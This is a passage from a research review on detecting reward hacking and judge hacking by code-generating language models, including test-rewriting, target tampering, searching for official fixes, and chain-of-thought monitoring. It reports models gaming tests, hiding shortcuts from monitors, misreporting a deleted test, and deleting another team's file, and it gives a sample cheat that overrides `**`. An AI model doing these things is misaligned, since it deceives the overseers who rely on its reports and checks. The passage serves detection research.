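Human review is unnecessary if the experimenter can calculate which submissions cheated. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a task. The solver must combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number once. It can edit both the file that defines the problem and the file that contains the test. The test-based reward is 1 if the test file, as the solver leaves it, reports success. The true reward is 1 if the solver's expression solves the original problem. A submission that earns the test-based reward but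 not the true one is a hack.

The two solvers cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first fine-tuned on another model's solutions and then trained by reinforcement learning on the test-based reward, cheated in 96.3% of its final answers, always by rewriting the test to return True. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained only by reinforcement learning, cheated in 60.7%. It didn't edit the test, but changed the target number in the problem file to one it could reach. A check for edited test files would therefore have caught all of the 7B model's cheating but none of the 3B model's.

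Comparing both files with the originals catches both kinds of cheating, because in this task a model can fake success only by changing something other than its answer. The comparison takes little enough compute to run throughout training, where Khalifa and colleagues used it to penalise cheating. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) later used *Countdown-Code* to test a trained detector.

Exact detection also let Khalifa and colleagues clean the solver's training data. The fine-tuning examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and the experimenters had followed the usual practice of keeping only those that passed the tests. Roughly 190 of the 15,599 examples (about 1.2%) were hacks that had passed the tests. Removing these before fine-tuning kept the 7-billion-parameter model's hacking near zero throughout later training, and the model ended with the highest true reward of any condition, about 0.78.

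The calculation doesn't work for ordinary code. To see whether the trained solvers also cheated on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, Khalifa and colleagues had to use a model as the detector. They gave GPT-5-nano each program and both the visible and hidden tests, which is more than the judges in *EvilGenie* had. GPT-5-nano's agreement with human labels (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across HumanEval and a second benchmark. With this detector, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's measured hacking rate rose from 4% before any of the training to 41% after it. The rate covers only programs that passed the visible tests, so it would leave out failed hacks like those *EvilGenie* found.

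*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies a related idea to realistic terminal and coding tasks, planting loopholes whose use a program can detect. This avoids relying on a judge, though an agent could still cheat without using a planted loophole.

### Rules over the syntax tree

A program's syntax tree is a structured breakdown of its code into definitions, assignments, calls and so on. Python can produce one without running the program, so a detector can search it for suspicious constructs quickly and cheaply. One such detector, about 300 lines long, came out of an evaluation of some 80 open-weight models on hard Python puzzles. Each puzzle is a function `f` that checks an answer, and the solver must write a function `g` whose result makes `f` return True. An invented example shows how a solver can cheat:

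```python
def f(x):
    return x ** 2 == 1522756

def g():
    class Fake:
        def __pow__(self, n):
            return 1522756
    return Fake()
```

The correct answer is 1234. The cheat returns an object that redefines `**`, so the check passes even though the solver never found the number.

The detector makes two passes over the tree. It first collects the imported modules and flags the program if any is on a short list of modules that have no honest use in a puzzle. It then looks for seven kinds of tampering, including classes that redefine operators, changes to `f`, changes to Python's built-in functions or imported modules, and code run from a string. It also follows renaming, so if a program stores `hashlib` as `h` and replaces one of `h`'s functions, the detector treats this as a change to `hashlib`.

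The detector made no mistakes on 70 labelled hacks and 26 clean programs, but its developers had refined the rules on labelled examples, and 26 clean programs are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 11%. The results on Microsoft's Phi-4 are more reassuring. The detector flagged five of the ordinary version's 2,500 answers, so its false-positive rate on those answers was at most 0.2%. The two versions trained to reason had 102 and 114 flags, far too many to be explained by errors at that rate.

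The detector's precision depends on the puzzle format. Redefining an operator is normal in ordinary Python, where a programmer might do it to sort objects or add vectors, so the same rules would flag much legitimate code. The detector also has no rule against hard-coding, and it doesn't need one for these puzzles, since a `g` that returns 1234 is a correct answer. A detector for *EvilGenie* would need almost the opposite rules.

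### False alarms when cheating is rare

When cheating is rare, a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of honest submissions can still be wrong about most of the submissions it flags. Suppose 50 of 10,000 submissions contain cheating and the detector catches 90% of them. It will correctly flag 45 submissions with cheating and wrongly flag about 100 honest ones.

| Submissions that cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest submissions flagged | Share of flags that are false |
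|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 92% |
| 0.8% | 72 | 99 | 58% |
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 1% |

If *c* is the share of submissions that cheat, the share of flags that are false is

(1 − c) × FPR / [(1 − c) × FPR + c × TPR]

This detector raises more false alarms than correct flags whenever fewer than about 1.1% of submissions cheat. Catching more cheats would hardly help. At a cheating rate of 0.8%, 55% of its flags would be wrong even if it caught every cheat. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would lower the share of wrong flags to 12%.

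The same arithmetic applies to published error rates. Gabor and colleagues cite an evaluation of GPT-5 by the research organisation METR, which found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs on longer, more complex tasks. The detector in that evaluation had a false-positive rate of 4.6% and missed 16.7% of hacks. If the 4.6% is a share of the honest runs, the detector would have flagged about 15 hacks and 35 honest runs, so around 70% of its flags would have been wrong.

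Like a raw acceptance rate, the share of flagged submissions can mislead. When 0.1% of submissions actually cheat, the detector in the table flags 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 4% of honest programs would give a 4% hacking rate for a solver that never cheated, but those false flags alone couldn't explain the 41% that Khalifa and colleagues measured after training.

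The usual remedy is to have people check the flagged submissions. In the 0.8% example, they would read 171 submissions instead of 10,000. CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards institute NIST, took this approach when it searched old evaluation records for cheating. A model-based tool read the transcripts, and people validated every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. CAISI warns that the tool may have missed some cases. Missed cases are hard to find by hand. In the 0.8% example, eight cheats remain among 9,829 unflagged submissions, so a reviewer sampling at random would read about 1,200 on average to find each one.

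### How often current models cheat

Recently measured cheating rates range from under 1% to well over half, depending on the model, the task and what counts as cheating. On 2 December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. The scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

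| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank relative to Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain, but it is clearly separated from Grok 4.7. Gray Swan's definition also covers more than gaming tests. It includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared build cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. A detector that reads submitted code would miss the deletion, so these scores can't be used directly as the cheating rate in the base-rate formula.

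*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) counts attempts by models to obtain the answer to a software repair problem instead of working it out. The problems were new to the models, and the environment was hardened so that the answer could not leak. Nearly every frontier model tried to find it anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Agents searched the repository's history for the official fix, then the underlying store of git objects, and then the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. These attempts could not succeed, so they didn't inflate any scores.

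In an environment that does leak the fix, the same behaviour would defeat most of the methods above. A copied fix is good code that passes the hidden tests and changes no test file. The evidence of copying is in the commands the agent ran, and perhaps in its reasoning.

A reported cheating rate depends as much on its denominator as on how cheating is defined. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at security challenges, where the usual way to cheat is to look up the solution. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, 37.1% of successes involved it. Only 41.5% of attempts succeeded, so cheated successes were about 15% of all attempts. NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from the same family of challenges, but the two audits covered different models and runs, so the denominator explains only part of the difference. Agents also can't be relied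 on to report their own cheating. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

A model's cheating rate also changes with what it is told and sees. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models, and defined cheating as passing an automated check without doing the task. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

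Detecting a cheat did not stop cheating from spreading. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat that teammates could still see, 34% of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. At the 2% rate, about a third of the flags from the detector in the table would be false, while at 44% almost none would be. A confirmed cheat is therefore a good reason to look harder at the agents that could see it and to remove it from their shared record.

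## Limiting what the judge sees of the solver's process

A detector may need to see a solver's commands and reasoning to find out that the solver copied a fix, but a judge of correctness might do better without them, because the same record contains the solver's arguments that its work is correct. Whoever sets up the judge can choose among several levels of access to this record. Each level below full access removes some ways of misleading the judge, but also some evidence.

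| What the judge sees | Manipulation this removes | Evidence this loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | None | None |
| Actions and their results, without reasoning | Invented progress, confident narration | Admissions of cheating, reasons for odd choices |
| Final code only | Also test runs that the agent staged or chose selectively | The commands behind the code, such as a search for the official fix, and all test results |
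| Execution results without code | Comments, variable names, padding, tidy but wrong code | Hard-coded answers, faults that no chosen input triggers, readability |
| Task only | Everything the solver wrote | Everything about the candidate |

A judge that sees the agent's actions but not its reasoning can still be misled, because the agent chooses its actions and may run only the tests it expects to pass. A judge that sees only the final code still reads the kinds of comments and names that changed verdicts in Moon and colleagues' experiments. Execution results contain neither, but they cover only the inputs that somebody ran. The hard-coded `second_largest` function, for example, returns the right answer on both of its tests, so a judge shown only those two results would have no reason to reject it. A judge that sees only the task cannot be misled by the solver, but it has no solution to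 assess, so it can only write its own answer to compare with the candidate's later.

### Judging a recorded attack

FALCON, a system for checking the security of generated code, gives its language-model judge an execution trace, which records what the program did, and withholds the source code. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* that this makes the judge's question easier, because the judge has to decide only whether one recorded run broke a security requirement instead of working out from the source how the program might behave on any input.

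The check has four steps:

1. A language model acting as the attacker writes scripts that call the changed parts of the program with hostile inputs. The scripts don't state what the right result would be.
2. A filter discards scripts that would produce misleading evidence.
3. A sandbox runs the remaining scripts and records inputs, return values, exceptions, side effects and the chain of function calls.
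4. Fixed rules look for crashes and for signs of known weaknesses. A language model judges only the traces that the rules leave undecided.

Suppose a function should read files only from an upload folder, and a script asks it for a file outside that folder. If the trace shows the function returning the file's contents, the code is insecure, no matter how reassuring its comments are.

FALCON filters the attacker's scripts because the attacker can also create false alarms. A script might open the secret file itself, print the contents and report a leak. FALCON rejects scripts that replace the function under attack or perform the sensitive operation themselves. It then uses the call record to confirm that the function caused the suspicious event. In tests on SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 repository-level tasks, these checks rejected 11.4% of the scripts.

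Le and colleagues had the same language models judge both source code and traces from CWEval, a set of 119 security-critical tasks. They count insecure code as the positive class, so the table shows their error rates as the share of cases each judge accepted, first from the source and then from the trace.

| Judge | Secure cases accepted | Insecure cases accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50% → 76% | 28% → 0.2% |
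| GPT-5-mini | 49% → 80% | 30% → 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63% → 96% | 27% → 29% |

With the trace, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 88.0%. All three judges got better at telling secure code from insecure code, but only GPT-5.2 became much less likely to accept insecure code. DeepSeek improved entirely because it rejected secure code less often.

The comparison favors traces because the inputs came from the benchmark's own security tests. In ordinary use, the attacker must first find a revealing input and may fail to do so. The language model also adds little to the complete system. The fixed rules alone were right in 97.5% of cases, and passing the undecided traces to GPT-5.2 raised this to 98.6%.

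#### Repairing code to satisfy the check

Le and colleagues also tested what happens when a solver revises its code to satisfy a security check. GPT-5.4-mini had up to five rounds to improve its CWEval programs, using feedback from one of four sources. Hidden tests then checked whether each program both worked and was secure. The table shows the changes from the first round to the fifth, in percentage points.

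| Source of feedback | Programs it called secure | Programs that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL, which scans source code with fixed rules | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Language-model judge reading the source | +16.0 | 0 |
| Attacker's tests, with its own expected outputs | +11.8 | −1.7 |

The judge that read the source approved many more programs by the end, although no more programs passed the hidden tests. This is judge hacking on code, and it took only a few rounds of revision, without training. One percentage point is roughly one task, so the small differences mean little, but the 16-point rise is about 19 programs.

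Running the code was not enough by itself. The attacker's tests also ran it, but the attacker had to state the correct output in advance, which Le and colleagues identify as a source of error. FALCON decides what the correct output should be only after the run. Even so, its approval rate rose eight points more than the true success rate.

The gains were much smaller on whole repositories. Across four coding models on SusVibes, FALCON's feedback raised the share of tasks that passed the security tests by 3 to 5 points, to between 17% and 25%. The share that passed the functional tests also rose slightly.

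When Le and colleagues used FALCON as a training reward, they left out the language model and used only the fixed rules. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coder then reached 68.7% on the hidden tests, compared with 57.1% when a static analyser supplied the security reward and 54.5% when a trained model did. This supports rewards based on execution, but it doesn't show that a language model reading traces would remain reliable in training.

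FALCON still depends on the attacker to find the flaw, on the filter to remove false evidence and on the rules to recognise a violation. During training, a program receives the full security reward unless a rule detects a violation, even if no script produced usable evidence. The solver can also still influence some of what the judge reads, because the trace includes the program's return values, output and logs. For example, a program could print a message claiming that it had blocked an attack.

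### Choosing between programs from test outcomes

The same approach can work for ordinary bugs. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) had Claude Opus 5 read two solutions to a short Python problem and write tests to tell them apart. They ran the tests on both solutions, then gave the task, the tests and the outcomes to Claude Sonnet 5, which judged which solution was better.

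The judge was right 86% of the time without seeing the code (95% interval 81–90) and 85% with it (79–89). In another version, where the test writer's prompt stated four times whether the judge would see the code, the figures were 88% and 87%. The judge needed only two or three tests per pair on average. Each condition used 100 pairs in both orders, too few to detect whether seeing the code helped or hurt by a few points.

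Both solutions in every pair were buggy, and the judge had to say which was better, so the result doesn't show how often a judge would accept a wrong program judged alone. Claude Fable 5.1 labelled the better solution, and the experimenters dropped any pair on which it was uncertain or disagreed with the hidden tests. This probably removed many of the hardest choices. The judge also never saw the code without the tests, so the experiment shows only that the code added little once the tests were available.

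This design moves the risk from the judge to the test writer. The writer reads both programs, including any persuasive comments, and decides which differences the judge will learn about. If one solution fails on negative numbers and the other on empty lists, a writer who tests only negative numbers decides the verdict against the first. The writer can also state a wrong expected result, so the prompt told the judge to check each expectation against the task.

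#### Giving a second writer a reason to object

Hudson and colleagues propose a scoring rule to discourage such omissions. A second writer can add tests to the first writer's set, and gains if the additions change the judge's verdict. Let S be a simplicity score, equal to 1 minus the number of tests divided by the maximum allowed. If S₁ is the score of the first writer's set and S₂ that of the expanded set, the first writer receives

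2S₁ − S₂ if the verdict stays the same

2S₁ − S₂ − 4 if the verdict changes

The second writer's score is the negative of the first's. Suppose the maximum is 20 tests and the first writer proposes four, so that S₁ is 0.8. If the second writer adds nothing, the first scores 0.8 and the second scores −0.8. If the second writer adds two tests that don't change the verdict, the scores are 0.9 and −0.9, so pointless additions slightly lower the second writer's score. If the two tests change the verdict, the scores are −3.1 and 3.1.

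Hudson and colleagues prove that the first writer's best strategy is to give the simplest set of tests whose verdict no further tests would change. The proof assumes that both writers have the same information and know how the judge will decide. Their method also rewards a changed verdict even if the new verdict is wrong, so a wrong objection could earn a reward if the judge misreads the test results.

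The experiment with Claude did not test this protection against a dishonest writer. The prompts described the game, but only the first writer took a turn, and nobody asked it to mislead the judge. Hudson and colleagues also trained eight open models with a related scoring rule. Six of them learned to use fewer tests, mostly without a clear loss in the judge's accuracy.

### What a judge loses without the source material

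Withholding the wrong material can make a judge nearly useless. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied what a judge saw while keeping the model and the rest of the prompt the same. It used seven public datasets covering tasks such as summarising, translating and answering questions, but not programming. A "blind" judge saw the output and sometimes the question, while an "informed" judge also saw the material that the output had to respect, such as a source article or a set of instructions.

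In one case, a system was asked what people typically pay to build an extra storey onto a house. It retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot. The reply alone contained no sign of the mistake, so even a much more capable judge could not have found it without the passages.

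Kumar and colleagues measured the loss on 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. They tested three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The judges' discrimination, calculated from the published figures, was between 0.13 and 0.17 without the document and between 0.55 and 0.59 with it. Access to the document therefore mattered far more than the choice among these three judges, even though the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

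#### Feedback from a blind judge

A judge that lacks the source material can also damage good work if a system acts on its complaints. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge's report to the model that had written the answer, asked it to revise, and scored the revision automatically. The table shows the percentage of requirements met or answers correct. The fourth column shows results for a model that was told to revise but received no report.

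| Task | Before | After a blind judge's report | After "revise" alone | After an informed judge's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 84% | 70% | 87% | 88% |
| Answering questions | 77% | 73% | 74% | 78% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 88% | 85% | 69% | 86% |

On instruction following, the model did worse with the blind judge's reports than with no report. With the reports, it fixed 90 unmet requirements but broke 331 that it had already met, compared with 98 fixed and 56 broken without a report. On a subset of 300 responses, three rounds of blind feedback lowered the share of requirements met from 85% to 68%.

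The judge in that experiment had unusually little information, since it saw neither the request nor the requirements. A more realistic version showed it the request but hid the requirements on format, length and content, as if they were in a separate system prompt. Revising based on its reports still lowered the score by 8 points, to about 14 points below the score from revising without a report. On question answering, where the blind judge saw the question, revising with its reports was not measurably more harmful than revising without them.

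Giving the judge the source material did not always make its feedback useful. With Gemini as the informed judge, the mathematics score ended slightly below where it started. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini, informed feedback raised scores on all three tasks, by 6 to 16 points, and blind feedback again lowered all three. Haiku's complaints were presumably more reliable than Gemini's.

A judge of code would be in a similar position if it saw a patch without the issue it should fix, or without the project's rules. Kumar and colleagues' results also suggest that the judge might not need the whole repository. In one test, a judge that saw only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, 11% of the text, found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text. But false alarms rose slightly, and finding the relevant parts of a codebase may be much harder.

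### The task's requirements and the solver's story

Judges do worse when source material is hidden from them, which seems to conflict with the studies in which the solver's reasoning misled judges, including *Gaming the Judge* and Tu and colleagues' work on reasoning chains. Much of the conflict disappears if one separates the standard the output had to meet from what the solver says about the output. For code, the task description, the project's conventions and the existing functions that a patch must work with set the standard. The solver's summary, explanation and reasoning are arguments that the patch meets it. Judges did worse when Kumar and colleagues withheld the standard, and also when *Gaming the Judge* added a false argument.

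FALCON and the test-outcome experiment fit neither description, because they withhold the code being judged. They can do this because the judge receives a record of the code's behaviour instead. The solver can influence that record only through how its program behaves, which is much harder to fake than a claim of success. Both judges also still know what the code is meant to do, from a set of security requirements in one case and the task description in the other.

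But the distinction doesn't settle every case. A docstring, the description at the top of a function, may be part of the task or something the solver added. When an agent writes a test, the expected result is the agent's claim, while the outcome of running the test is an observation. An agent may also have edited a repository file that the judge takes as a fixed requirement, so the safest version to show is the one from before the attempt.

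Material that did not come from the solver can also mislead a judge. Kumar and colleagues had a judge evaluate news summaries, first with only the source article and then with a good human-written summary as well. Adding the human summary lowered the judge's discrimination from 0.54 to 0.24, because the judge rejected accurate sentences that the human summary omitted. A reference did improve the judge's verdicts in one of the question-answering datasets, where each question had a single right answer. A reference implementation may be more like the human summary than the single right answer, because it is one of many acceptable programs. That would fit the earlier finding, cited by He and colleagues, that references did not generally help in judging code.

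The solver's account is sometimes true. Withholding honest reasoning made o4-mini reject more successful attempts in *Gaming the Judge*, and the verifier in *R2E-Gym* did slightly worse without the agent's thoughts. The distinction identifies what a judge must have, but not whether showing it the rest helps more than it harms. That depends on how often the solver's account is misleading, which optimisation can change.

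### A trace can support a wrong answer

Access to the trace can also change the question a judge answers. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) tested agents that could list folders and read files, and had to find where a function or class was defined in one of 16 Python repositories. The paper's main contribution is a language for writing rules about the order and content of an agent's actions. One rule checked whether every file and name in the answer appeared in something the agent had read.

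The study covered 1,917 runs by three models and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as both a trace-aware and a trace-blind judge. The trace-aware judge saw the question, the trace and the answer, and decided whether the trace supported every claim. The trace-blind judge saw only the question and the answer, and decided whether the answer was correct.

Answers were often correct but unsupported by what the agent had read, or supported but wrong. With ordinary instructions, Qwen3.5-397B gave the right location in about half its runs, but in none of those had it read everything its answer mentioned. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that large models answer from memory. In 48% of Qwen3.5-9B's runs, the answer was wrong even though everything it named appeared in the files the model had read. For example, an agent might open one file, name it as the location, and never open the file that held the definition.

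The rule counted 20.9% of all answers as supported, but the trace-aware judge counted only 6.4%. Some answers pass the rule only because the agent declined to answer and so made no claims that could break it. When Qwen3.5-397B was given stricter instructions to refuse if it lacked evidence, 92% of its passing answers were refusals.

The trace-blind judge had to rely on its own memory of the repositories. The published agreement and precision figures imply that it accepted about 35% of Qwen3.5-397B's correct answers and 5% of its wrong ones, so it could tell them apart somewhat. For Qwen3.5-9B, it accepted about a third of both, which is no better than guessing. A judge without the trace may therefore be able to distinguish correct from wrong answers for one solver but not for another, even on the same questions.

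These results don't show whether seeing the trace makes a judge of correctness more accurate, because the two judges answered different questions. An evaluator must choose the question first, because a correct answer from memory should fail if the agent was supposed to read the code before answering, but pass if only the location matters. The task was also to find code, and judges may use a trace differently when an agent has written code.

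### Reading the reasoning without penalising it

A solver's reasoning can mislead a judge of correctness, but it can also be the best evidence for detecting cheating. A solver's claim to have fixed a bug is weak evidence that the bug is fixed, because unsuccessful solvers can make it too. But a plan to skip the tests or delete a failing one is strong evidence of cheating, since an honest solver has little reason to write it. In the session that Zhang described, the agent's reasoning mentioned the test it had deleted, while its summary listed the test as converted.

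In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI made an early case for letting a monitor read a coding agent's reasoning. Their language-model monitor caught more cheating when it read the reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. They also found that heavy training against suspicious reasoning could teach the agent to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

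In a more recent example from Google, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. They use this example to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

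The first of those figures measures words, not behaviour. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a collection of comments on the forum LessWrong. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the solutions were probably getting worse.

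A rough example combines the two results. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that this number rose by 26%, as the associated features did. The shortcuts mentioned in its reasoning, which a reader could easily catch, would have fallen by a tenth, from about 89 to 80, while the unmentioned ones would have quadrupled, from about 11 to 46.

The same numbers support reading the model's reasoning. The model mentioned almost 89% of its shortcuts before the penalty took effect, and still mentioned about 64% at the end. A detector that ignored the reasoning would have missed a clue to most of the cheating at both points. But reasoning that mentions no shortcut is not a sign of honesty, particularly after training that penalized such mentions.

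The penalty has this effect because a solver can avoid it either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of the cheats that a solver discusses and 30% of those it doesn't. Hidden cheats are then penalised a third as often as open ones but receive the same reward for passing the tests. Training will therefore favour hidden cheats over open ones, even if it makes cheating less common overall.

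Google's example was one small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty could not take the reasoning into account, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty, and not training in general, caused the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. The size of the effect could be quite different for another model or a stronger penalty. Cheng also reports that Gemini models score higher than OpenAI's on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models control what they write in their reasoning. Pressure on the reasoning might more easily change what such models write, though nobody has shown that this explains Google's result.

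An evaluator can keep some of the benefit of reading the solver's reasoning by separating detection from reward. The judge that supplies the reward would see only the code and its behaviour, while a detector outside the training loop would read the reasoning and pass suspicious cases to people. If those people penalised each flagged answer, the pressure on the solver to hide its reasoning would return. They could instead use the flags to repair a faulty test or remove a loophole, which changes what earns a reward without punishing the solver for describing the exploit.

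### The comparison on code that is still missing

None of these experiments tested the same judge on the same coding attempts at every level of access. Jain and colleagues came closest, with verifiers that saw the whole trajectory, the trajectory without thoughts, or only the patch. However, they trained a separate verifier for each view and did not test one that saw execution results without code. Le and colleagues compared source code with traces, but the traces came from inputs chosen to reveal a flaw. Hudson and colleagues compared test outcomes with and without the code, but they used short programs whose writers had no stake in the verdict.

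A direct test would be to show one judge the same attempts at every level of access to the solver's process and measure its true- and false-positive rates against hidden tests. The second step would be to optimise a separate copy of the solver against the judge at each level and measure the rates again. This step matters most because seeing the solver's reasoning can make the judge more accurate while that reasoning is honest, but can also give the solver an easier way to win approval once it is optimised. For judges of code, nobody yet knows how much optimisation it would take for that disadvantage to outweigh the initial gain in accuracy.

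## Judges that solve or run the code before deciding

A judge that sees only the finished code has to decide whether it looks right. If the judge first solves the problem itself or runs the program, its verdict should depend less on how convincing the code looks.

### Committing to an answer first

Zhou tried three ways of making a judge, Qwen3-4B, solve grade-school mathematics problems itself. The answers it judged came from the solver that had learned to fool it in self-play.

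- To recompute, the judge sees the question and the candidate, and the prompt tells it to solve the problem before scoring and to reject if unsure.
- In commit-first judging, the judge also sees both, but must write "My answer:" and its own result before making any comparison. The candidate passes only if the two results match.
- In blind solving, the judge sees only the question. The candidate again passes only if it matches the judge's answer.

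Suppose the right answer is 76 and the solver has written a tidy derivation of 86. A judge told to recompute the answer can still find the derivation convincing and give it full marks. A commit-first judge that has already written 76 must reject the derivation because the two answers differ.

The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute, but only 1.2% when it committed to its own answer first. Those tests used 128 questions, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer. When the judge solved all 1,319 questions in the full set blind, it accepted 1.0–1.2% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. Llama-3.1-8B's discrimination also rose, from 0.08 under ordinary scoring to 0.91 when it committed first.

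The false-positive rate was as low when the judge could see the candidate as when the candidate was hidden. Zhou concludes that the judge's commitment to its own answer keeps it from being swayed.

The comparison with recomputing doesn't isolate the effect of the early commitment, because the strict matching rule and the room to work could each have contributed to the improvement. Zhou's standard prompt asks for only scores and a short explanation, so a judge told to recompute may have had no room to work out the answer. No rule required it to reject an answer that differed from its own.

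Judging software rarely includes this defence. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) examined the default judge prompts of eight widely used evaluation frameworks. Of the 24 prompts for tasks with a right answer, none required the judge to commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate's. Nine told the judge to work out the problem with the candidate's answer already in view. A copied typing error shows that all nine derive from one prompt.

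### The independence bound

Matching also limits how many wrong answers a judge can accept. Let *c* be the correct answer to a problem, *a* a wrong candidate and *b* the judge's own answer. The judge accepts only if *b* = *a*. Since *a* is wrong, *b* must then be wrong too, so the judge can accept a wrong candidate only on a problem that it has itself got wrong:

FPR = P(b = a) ≤ P(b ≠ c) = 1 − solve accuracy

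These probabilities are for problems on which the candidate is wrong. If the candidate does not influence *b*, the solve accuracy is the judge's accuracy when it works alone. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it could reason, so its false-positive rate should be at most about 7%. The measured rate of 1.2% is lower because the judge's mistakes usually differed from the solver's.

A rate above the bound means that the judge's verdict was not independent of the candidate. The judge that was told to recompute exceeded the bound by 64.9 percentage points. If it solved each problem and compared the results, the candidate must have changed the judge's own answers. Zhou shows that the judge's answer would then carry at least 2 × 0.649² = 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits, of information about the candidate. If the judge skipped the comparison, the excess shows only that it ignored its instructions.

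An evaluator has to measure how accurately the judge solves the problems that the solver gets wrong, which are probably harder than average. If a judge solves 80% of all problems but only half of the ones that the solver gets wrong, it could accept up to 50% of wrong answers, rather than 20%. The judge will also reject correct answers to any problem that it gets wrong.

#### Blind solving as a training reward

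Zhou also repeated the self-play loop with the blind-solving verdict as the reward. Across three seeds, the blind-solving judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, whereas the ordinary judge's false-positive rate on the same questions rose from 65% to 89%. The new reward prevented judge hacking, but the solver's accuracy stayed about the same with either reward.

The defence also worked with Gemma-3-12B as the solver and Qwen3-4B as the blind judge. The judge's false-positive rate was about 0.5% in all three runs, and its acceptance rate stayed almost equal to the solver's true accuracy. Only two of these runs are evidence that the defence prevented a rise in acceptance, because on the third seed Gemma's acceptance rate did not rise even under the ordinary reward.

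Testing one judge with both methods on the same answers gives stronger evidence. Qwen3-4B scored the answers that Gemma had learned to write in the two hacked runs, and accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong ones. When it solved the problems blind, it accepted 0.5% and 1.0%. However, it could use up to 2,048 tokens to reason when solving blind, while the scoring judges in these runs had 256.

These experiments suit the method unusually well because the judge could solve most of the problems that Zhou's deliberately weakened solver got wrong. In practice, people often want a judge for problems that even the best available models can barely solve, and the bound allows many more errors there.

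### Why programs are harder to match

The bound requires an exact match, but correct programs for the same task are rarely identical. In Zhou's experiment on LiveCodeBench, the judge therefore committed to a sketch of an algorithm and then decided whether the candidate was right. That decision again relies on judgement instead of an exact match, so the bound doesn't apply.

The table shows the judge–truth gap when each judge chose among the same sixteen programs per problem. In the last column, the judge had to commit to a complete runnable program instead of a sketch.

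| Judge | Ordinary scoring | Commit to a sketch | Commit to a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 points | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reported | 30.8 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 22.7 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | not reported | 22.5 | 19.7 |

Having the judge commit to its own solution first removed only about 40% of the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap, and the 14-billion-parameter judge did little better. The smallest judge got worse, most likely because its own solutions were mostly wrong. With a single program per problem, the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap fell to zero. Selecting among several programs brought the error back, so an audit of single programs would have missed it.

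#### When the judge's own answer is wrong

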